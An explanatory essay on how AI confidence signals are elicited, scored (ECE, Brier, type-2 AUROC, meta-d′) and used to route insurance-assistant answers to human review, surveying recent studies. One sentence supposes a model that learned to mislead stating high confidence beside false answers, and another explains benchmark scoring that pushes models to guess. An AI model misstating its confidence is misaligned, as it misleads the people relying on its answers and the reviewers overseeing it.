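# When Can an AI System's Own Confidence Be Trusted?

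## What a confidence signal is and how it is scored

A confidence signal is a number attached to an AI system's answer and read as the chance that the answer is right. Interest in such numbers has grown with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so someone who does not already know the answer needs another way to spot likely errors.

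Suppose an insurance company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 100%. Answers at 90% or above go straight to the customer, and an employee checks the rest first. This arrangement is called selective answering. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that passes a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for a clinical language model, which should answer "I don't know" when key patient information is missing, so that a clinician reviews the case.

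If the signal works, a low number flags a likely error before anyone has looked up the correct answer, but it doesn't measure how much harm the error would cause. The company's rule treats 95% confidence about the office's opening hours the same as 95% confidence about whether a policy covers an operation, although a mistake about the operation would harm the customer far more. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) points out that even slight uncertainty about a catastrophic outcome can justify choosing a less certain option whose failure would do less harm. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a referral.

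The number also doesn't show what the model is trying to do. A model that picked up a tendency to mislead during training could write "97%" beside a false answer. A correct answer can also be unfit to release. For example, accurate instructions for disabling a burglar alarm may well deserve high confidence, but nobody should release them.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest confidence signal is stated confidence, a number the model writes when the operator asks how likely an answer is to be right. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes two common ways to ask. One shows the model a candidate answer and asks for a number from 0 to 100, and the other has the model reason step by step before giving the number. Some operators instead ask for a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or ask the model to either keep or withdraw an answer. The way the operator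 asks is called the elicitation format.

Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Token-probability confidence combines the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Multiplying them would penalize long answers, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, and the confidence is its cube root, about 0.71.

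The average log-probability of an answer measures how expected its wording was, which depends only partly on the facts. A correct answer therefore scores lower if its phrasing is unusual. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), independent researcher Cacioli describes this average as a measure of fluency for that reason, and uses it as a confidence signal only if accuracy rises with it.

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of the trouble, because the operator can read off the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe a workaround called P(True) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The model first answers the question. The operator then asks it in a separate prompt whether that answer is true. The signal is the probability the model assigns to "true" as against "false".

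Stated and token-based confidence can overlap. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that starts the model's answer with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. If 9 has probability 0.6, 7 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, an operator who reads only the text would most likely see "0.9", but the weighted average is 0.54 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.80 because it includes the lower digits.

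Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 independently drawn answers agree, the confidence in the majority answer is 14/20, or 70%. This requires a rule for which answers count as the same, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" are worded differently. A refinement called semantic entropy, which *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) lists among the sampling methods, allows for such differences. All of these methods rely on the idea that a model that knows something will keep giving the same answer. But a model that has learned a common misconception will also repeat it, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

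A probe estimates confidence from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. To build one, researchers collect the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a small formula that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe, the type that *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) discusses, is little more than a weighted sum of the activations. The probe's output is a confidence signal, although the model never writes it down. This signal depends on the labeled answers, so a probe fitted to history questions reflects whatever separated right from wrong answers to those questions.

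An operator's access to the model often determines which of these they can use. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods by what they require. Eleven need only the model's output text, so they work with any commercial service. The other 16 need token probabilities or internal states, which many providers do not expose. Sampling needs no special access, but twenty answers cost roughly twenty times as much as one.

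So a single answer can have several confidence signals, and they may not match. The statement "the model was 90% confident" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies which signal it refers to.

### Calibration and discrimination

One might want two different things from a confidence score. The first is calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy. Of all the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Guo and colleagues write this as a conditional probability, P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

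Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli gives an example of how widely discrimination and calibration can differ. Model A gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones, and is right 80% of the time.

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless to the insurance company, because it gives all 100 answers the same 90% confidence and no threshold can separate the ten wrong answers from the rest. At a 90% threshold, every answer passes and the employee sees none of them, while at 91% all 100 go to the employee.

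Model B is poorly calibrated. Its answers at 95% confidence are always right and its answers at 60% are always wrong, so neither figure matches its actual accuracy. It would still work very well for the company, because the 80 answers that go out would all be correct and the 20 errors would all go to the employee.

A fixed cut-off such as 90% relies on some calibration as well as discrimination. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Discrimination is perfect, but under the company's rule every error goes straight to a customer. A threshold of 99.5% would have caught every error, but the company could only know that after checking a batch of answers against the truth.

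One of the two faults is easier to repair than the other. An engineer with labeled examples can recalibrate a model by fitting a formula that converts its raw confidence into better-calibrated probabilities. In the 100/99 case, the formula would leave 100% unchanged and turn 99% into 0%. No formula can separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because the model gives every answer 90% and any formula would give them all the same new value. Telling them apart requires information other than the confidence score.

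### The scores, worked on five answers

Researchers compress these properties into a few standard scores. Suppose a model answers five questions as follows.

| Answer | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | right |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.70 | right |
| 5 | 0.50 | wrong |

Accuracy is 3/5, or 0.60, and average confidence is 0.78, so the model is overconfident overall. Five answers are far too few for a real evaluation, but they show the arithmetic.

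Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual score for calibration. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so one first groups them into ranges, or bins. In each bin one compares average confidence with accuracy, and then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

With bins of width 0.2, answers 1, 2 and 3 fall together between 0.8 and 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.90 and their accuracy 2/3, a gap of 0.233. Answer 4 has a bin to itself, with a gap of |1 − 0.70| = 0.30, and so does answer 5, with a gap of |0 − 0.50| = 0.50. The result is

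ECE = (3/5 × 0.233) + (1/5 × 0.30) + (1/5 × 0.50) = 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.30

A score of zero would be perfect. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.50.

ECE depends on the bins the analyst chooses. The same five answers give an ECE of 0.18 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.32 with ten bins. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, as happens here with answers 3 and 4, while narrow bins hold few answers each, which makes the accuracy measured in each bin noisy. Comparing ECE figures from two papers makes little sense unless both used the same binning.

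The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 article on weather forecasting, needs no bins. Code a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract that from the confidence, square the difference and average:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

For the five answers, the squared differences are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.7225, 0.09 and 0.25. They add up to 1.075, so their average is 0.215. A lower score is better. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Answer 3, which was wrong at 85% confidence, accounts for about two thirds of the total.

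Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, an article on human confidence, show how the Brier score breaks into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Calibration error is the squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Resolution measures how far accuracy at the different confidence levels spreads around the overall accuracy, so better discrimination improves the score. Model A's Brier score is 0.09 + 0 − 0 = 0.09, and Model B's is 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16 = 0.074. Model B therefore has the better Brier score, although Model A has higher accuracy and lower ECE.

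But the Brier score also rewards high accuracy, so it does not measure discrimination alone. A model that gave every answer 99% confidence and was right 99% of the time would score 0.0099, far better than Model B, even though its confidence could not identify a single error.

Type-2 AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half:

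Type-2 AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Three of the five answers are right and two are wrong, which gives six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Answers 1 and 2 each have higher confidence than both wrong answers, which accounts for four pairs. Answer 4, at 0.70, has higher confidence than answer 5 but lower confidence than answer 3. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, for a score of 0.83. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

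AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of right answers released against the share of wrong answers released as the release threshold moves from high to low. In the example, a threshold of 0.90 releases two of the three right answers and neither of the wrong ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 adds a wrong answer and no right one. "Type 2" means that the judgment being tested is about the model's own answer, whereas a type-1 judgment is about the world.

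AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all five would lower the average from 0.78 to 0.39 and make the model underconfident instead of overconfident, but the AUROC would still be 0.83.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| ECE (each confidence level in its own bin) | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Released from 100 questions at a 90% threshold | 100, of which 10 wrong | 80, none wrong |

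### d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio

Type-2 AUROC tends to rise when the questions get easier. Fleming and Lau explain why with an extreme case in which someone guesses at random between two options. Half the guesses are right by luck, and the guesser has no basis for telling them from the rest, however good that person is at self-assessment. Two models with different AUROCs may therefore differ only in how well they answer the questions.

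Psychologists dealt with this by measuring the two abilities in the same units. The first stage of their experiments is a task with a correct answer, and the second is a separate rating of confidence in the answer given. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, for example, the task was to judge whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise.

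The quantity d′ (read "d-prime") comes from the first task alone. Call a clockwise pattern correctly reported as clockwise a hit, and a counterclockwise pattern wrongly reported as clockwise a false alarm. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With hits on 84% of clockwise patterns and false alarms on 16% of counterclockwise ones, the two z-values are about 1 and −1, and d′ is about 2. Behind the formula is a simple picture. Each pattern produces some amount of internal evidence, the evidence for the two kinds of pattern forms two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. A d′ of 0 means the curves coincide and the person is guessing.

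An ideal observer would base confidence on the same evidence as the answer, and would be more confident the further that evidence lay from the dividing line between "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". For such an observer, d′ and the position of the dividing line completely determine how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would have needed to produce the confidence ratings a real person gave.

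M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7. On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, this means that 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost when participants rated their confidence. A value of 1 means that no evidence was lost. Values above 1 are possible when confidence draws on information that the answer did not, such as a second thought after the participant answered.

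This ratio is useful because it is meant to allow a fair comparison of self-assessment on easy and hard tasks. However, the assumed bell curves must be at least roughly right, and the ratio can vary widely when d′ is close to zero. Most importantly, the first task must have two options. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, examined 17 measures using only two-choice data, because most of the measures apply only to such data.

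Servajean and Servajean used the design from human studies to test language models. In one task, the model decided whether a sentence was missing a "the" and then rated its confidence from 1 to 5. But most questions people ask a chatbot are not two-way choices. An open question ("Who wrote *Middlemarch*?") does not provide a separate d′, and an M-ratio computed only from right and wrong answers may not measure what its name suggests.

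### The inference setup

All of these scores describe a trained model under a particular inference setup, meaning the numerical precision, temperature, prompt, reasoning budget and tools chosen to run it. Further training is not part of the setup because it produces a different model.

Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses to store each of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Using fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory and time but rounds the weights, which can change the probabilities the model computes.

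Temperature adjusts those probabilities before the model picks a token. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives two possible one-word answers probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at temperature 1, these become 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Repeated sampling would then show about 94% agreement at the lower temperature and 67% at the higher one, even though the model and the question are the same. Token-probability confidence changes in the same way, but only if the operator reads it after the adjustment.

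The prompt covers everything the model receives, including the elicitation format. Servajean and Servajean list several choices in their experiments that could have changed the outcome, including the number of points on the confidence scale. They also submitted sentences one at a time rather than in batches, and asked for the answer and the confidence together rather than in two successive prompts.

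The reasoning budget is how much intermediate text the model may generate before it gives its final answer. Tools are outside resources it may use, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. When the model uses a search engine, whether its answer is right depends partly on the search results, so a confidence signal that worked without search must also reflect errors from this new source.

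Cacioli's paper gives a fairly complete record. It lists the four models and their compressed five-bit format, the version of the software that ran them, the graphics card, and the seven temperatures, from 0.1 to 2.0, at which each model answered every question. A record for an assistant in daily use would also need the exact prompt, the reasoning budget, the tools, and the dates when any of these changed.

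## The view that measured confidence is a usable safeguard

Defenders of confidence signals argue that a company can use an AI system's confidence score to decide where its reviewers should spend their time. For this to work, the score must be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones, and someone must have checked this on questions with known answers. The score doesn't need to be perfect or amount to self-knowledge.

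### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that at the insurance company an employee's check costs $5, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $50 on average. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50. Checking it costs $5 either way. The company should therefore release the answer when

(1 − p) × error cost < review cost

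which rearranges to

p > 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

With these costs the threshold is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. Releasing an answer with a 95% chance of being right costs $2.50 on average, so it goes out. At 80% the expected cost is $10, so the employee sees it first. If an error cost $500, the threshold would be 0.99.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking a mistake. Recent papers often write the rule with a penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining to answer scores 0, so answering scores better on average than declining when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The insurance figures give the same result. Releasing a right answer saves the $5 check, and releasing a wrong one costs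 $45 more than checking it would have, so λ is 9 and the threshold is 9/10.

This derivation assumes the employee catches every error. If the employee misses one wrong answer in five, checking a wrong answer saves only $40 on average, and the threshold drops to 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, accordingly counts human review as part of the system under evaluation.

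The p in the rule is the real chance that the answer is right, which nobody observes. The company has only the signal, so it must first test how often answers are right at each value of the signal. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 84% of the time in testing, and answers at 99% are right 93% of the time, the cut-off belongs at 99%. An overconfident model can still be useful, as long as its overconfidence is known and steady.

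### Releasing more answers or making fewer errors

Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate among released answers, but it also sends more work to reviewers. Researchers call this error rate "selective risk" and the share of answers released "coverage".

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a small model to read reports of medical trials and choose whether a treatment had significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The model's confidence was measured as the probability it gave to its chosen option, recalibrated on separate questions. On 1,218 test questions, the model made 89 errors, a rate of 7.3%. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, and the top 35% contained no errors.

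At the insurance company's prices, and with reviewers who catch everything, the options would compare as follows.

| Policy | Answers reviewed | Errors released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 89 | $4,450 |
| Review everything | 1,218 | 0 | $6,090 |
| Review the least confident 20% | 243 | 25 | $2,465 |
| Review the least confident 65% | 791 | 0 | $3,955 |

The reviewers would find 64 of the 89 errors by reading a fifth of the answers, compared with about 18 in a random fifth. This is the strongest kind of evidence for the view, although the conditions were favorable: Li had trained the model for this one task, there were only three possible answers, and the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions.

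How good the trade can be depends on how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two signals on the same answers to 2,000 trivia questions. One was the model's recalibrated P(True), and the other came from a "selector", a separate adapted version of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to tell right from wrong. Type-2 AUROC, which measures this separation, was 0.85 for the selector and 0.78 for P(True). At a threshold of 0.85, the P(True) filter released two of the 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21%, with an error rate of 11%.

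Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 graded answers to fit a new formula to the old P(True) score, but this brought no improvement. The selector's advantage came from information about the questions and answers that P(True) alone had not captured.

### "Mostly know what they know"

The claim that language models can supply a usable confidence signal goes back largely to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, studied models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. Nearly all the tests used base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

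On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters closely matched its accuracy. Calibration generally improved with model size. The researchers also had the models answer open questions, including trivia, arithmetic and programming problems, and then measured P(True). When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

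"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports substantial exceptions to the claim in its title. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the answer options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse. P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on a task that asks for the last word of a passage. Calibration on the unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

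Companies now train chatbots extensively after the text-prediction stage, partly on human ratings of their answers. Kadavath and colleagues found one early model of this kind badly miscalibrated, though flattening its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) still reports a gap in calibration between base models and models trained to follow instructions. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26%.

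Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer an explanation for some of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who optimize for benchmarks end up with models that guess.

Even so, the probabilities inside a modern chatbot can be informative. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o four-option factual questions, and it answered 64% correctly. Its confidence, measured from token probabilities, was far too extreme and needed rescaling with a temperature of 4.1. But its Type-2 AUROC was 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time.

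The same experiment suggests that the operator should apply the threshold instead of leaving the decision to the model. When Kumaran and colleagues added an option to abstain, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, yet accuracy on the rest rose only to 69%. Ranking the answers by a signal with an AUROC of 0.90 and withholding the bottom 57% would probably have raised accuracy much more. The comparison is imperfect because the new prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* supports the same conclusion. The models it tested kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for being right.

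### How well stated confidence does now

Operators who can't see token probabilities often have to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this on 11 models and six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. The questions included science trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law school admission test. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. Answers with higher confidence were considerably more likely to be right, as a safeguard based on confidence requires.

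The models were overconfident on the logic problems, where they got 59% right, but mostly underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. It arises when accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject matter. The test gives the model a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

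Recalibration is harder when a system answers both easy and hard questions. A formula fitted to the mixture converts each stated confidence into the average accuracy across it. The adjusted confidence will be too low on the easy questions and too high on the hard ones, where the company most needs the reviewer.

The five models marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the other six. They also gave finer-grained numbers. The other models reported a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, so raising the threshold from 91% to 94% would change very little. However, the analysis kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems.

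ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter of the questions required spatial reasoning and a quarter precise calculation. Another quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text, and the rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

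Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. Such a guesser is an odd baseline, because their confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to release. A more informative baseline is a model of the same accuracy that always states its average accuracy. That model would have no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score would be the outcome variance, accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

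| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

On this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 has useful confidence, although it misses the random-guessing mark. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better if it had given a confidence of 55 for every answer. It belongs to the same generation as one of the two best models, so an operator can't infer how useful a model's confidence is from its maker or release date.

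These scores may somewhat overstate how well the models can tell when they are wrong. A model can often recognize an unknowable question from its wording, and lowering its confidence there improves its score even if it can't pick out its errors among ordinary questions, which are mostly what an insurance assistant would face.

Other tests gave worse results. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that the larger of their 12 models had calibration errors near zero on multiple-choice medical questions, but every model's error was between 49% and 84% on short factual questions without options. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) found all five models overconfident on 300 questions about future events. Wu and colleagues confirm that recalibration helps in such cases, but it may leave very few answers above the threshold. The P(True) filter was safe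 in this sense but nearly worthless, because it released only two answers out of 2,000.

### Training models to report confidence

If a model states its confidence poorly, a developer can train it to do better. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in this way. For each training question, they drew many answers from the model, measured how often the answers agreed, and looked up how accurate the model usually was at that level of agreement. They then trained each model to state that accuracy as its confidence. After training, the model needed to generate only one answer per question to state its confidence.

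The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new mathematics questions, GPT-4.1-mini's Type-2 AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy barely changed, so more correct answers can't explain the improvement.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested the models on three unfamiliar sets of questions, on common misconceptions, medicine and law. They also trained some models on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence did after each kind of training.

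| Test questions | Before training (AUROC / ECE) | Trained to state a number | Trained to compare pairs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training on numbers mostly carried over to the new subjects. Neither the gain in AUROC on law nor the apparent drop in calibration on misconceptions was statistically significant. A drop would make sense, because the training targets came from agreement between answers, and a model repeats a misconception consistently.

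Training models to choose between two questions did not make their stated confidence numbers better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training them to state numbers did not make them better at choosing between questions either, with one exception in medicine. If the models had simply learned to report a single internal estimate of their own reliability, training on either task should have improved the other. The practical lesson for operators is to train and test the exact form of confidence that the system will use.

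Some researchers want to remove the separate number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, and notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce distinct behavior at different targets. Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain across 12 training runs of this kind, while the separate selector helped in all three of its runs.

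### What has to stay the same

An operator who sets a confidence threshold from test results assumes that a given score will correspond to the same accuracy in use as it did in testing. This must be true for the questions customers actually ask and for the model as it runs at the time. The test results must also hold up on a second sample of questions and under any change to the model's temperature setting.

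The selector from the trivia experiment failed when Terven and colleagues applied it, with its calibration unchanged, to a second collection of short factual questions. At the 0.85 threshold, 34% of the released answers were wrong, when at most 15% should have been. The system's average score over the two thresholds they tested was negative, so releasing no answers would have scored better. A partial human check found that the automatic grading had rejected some correct answers, but fixing those errors still left the score below zero.

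The model can also change while the questions stay the same. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that some hosted services may alter a model's weights or the way they run it without changing its version name. If answers that were right 90% of the time in testing are now right 70% of the time, releasing each one costs the insurance company an average of $15 instead of $5, but the confidence scores may look the same.

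## The view that stated confidence is not self-knowledge

Sceptics argue that a model's stated confidence is mostly a judgment of how hard a question looks, not knowledge about itself. A confidence threshold can still work in that case, because hard-looking questions produce more wrong answers, so low confidence will flag many errors. But the same judgment would work equally well for any other model, and it would miss the errors that come from gaps in this model's own knowledge.

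Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, make the most direct case for this view. They tested whether a model can tell which questions it in particular can answer before trying them. They used 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two sets) and scientific programming. Each model said yes or no to whether it could answer each question, and separately attempted the question. On most benchmarks, they withheld some helpful material, such as the encyclopedia passage containing the answer, and the model had to judge whether it could answer without it.

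### One scale of difficulty

Yes-or-no judgments are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes far more readily than others. If Model A answers yes to the easiest 80 of 100 questions and Model B to the easiest 40, they disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Yet they agree completely about which questions are harder, and differ only in their threshold for answering yes.

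Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes or no as a hidden continuous judgment falling above or below a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden judgments correlate. For Models A and B it would be 1. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scales that could account for all the correlations. If every model had its own sense of what it knew, no single scale would account for much of the correlation.

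On the general-knowledge questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' hidden judgments. One scale also dominated on the academic and legal questions, but less strongly. The models mostly ranked the questions similarly but differed in how readily they answered yes. The method's assumptions did not hold for mathematics and programming, so Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

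A shared confidence scale isn't a fault in itself, because if all models find the same questions hard, they should all be less confident about those questions. The models' actual results on the general-knowledge questions also followed one main scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation. But the confidence and performance scales matched poorly once Moran and Whiting removed the obvious cases, which were questions that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models got right, and questions that nearly all or almost none of the models said they could answer.

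| Questions | Correlation between the two scales, all questions | Contested questions only |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Academic subjects | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Scientific programming | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Law | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Some of this fall is a statistical effect, since cutting off both ends of a range weakens almost any correlation. The correlation hardly moved, from 0.36 to 0.34, when the researchers asked models that had solved a competition problem with help whether they could have solved it without help. But for general knowledge, the confidence scale explains about 35% of the variation in difficulty across all questions and only about 5% across the contested ones.

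Other confidence signals, such as the consistency of a model's answers, also partly reflect how hard a problem is for models in general. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded mathematics problems in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers agreed. Among problems the model had originally solved, inconsistency still had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of other models that failed.

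### When two models disagree about what they can do

Models that share a scale could still have some self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting tested for this with pairs of models. If models do have self-knowledge, then when one says it can answer a question and another says it can't, the first should be right more often. They scored each pair with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0 means that a difference in confidence doesn't predict which model will do better.

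The average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on competition mathematics. Even these small values need careful interpretation, because a model that always answered no and always failed would score high when paired with any good model, even though its constant "no" carries no information about individual questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared except in competition mathematics.

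A shuffling test partly answers the objection that a single yes or no is too crude to reveal much. The researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model while keeping every yes or no attached to its own result. Each model's confidence stayed exactly as informative as before, but its judgments were no longer matched with other models' judgments on the same questions. The pairwise scores were then clearly higher than the unshuffled ones, again except in competition mathematics. The yes-or-no judgments did contain usable information, but the models shared nearly all of it.

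The mathematics exception came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length before answering, where the median tau was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models had often solved it first and then reported how the attempt went.

Moran and Whiting don't count confidence that comes from trying the problem as self-knowledge. That distinction may not matter to an operator. The insurance company receives a confidence number with a finished answer, so the model has always attempted the problem by then. This is the main difference between the study and a deployed system, and addressing it requires other evidence.

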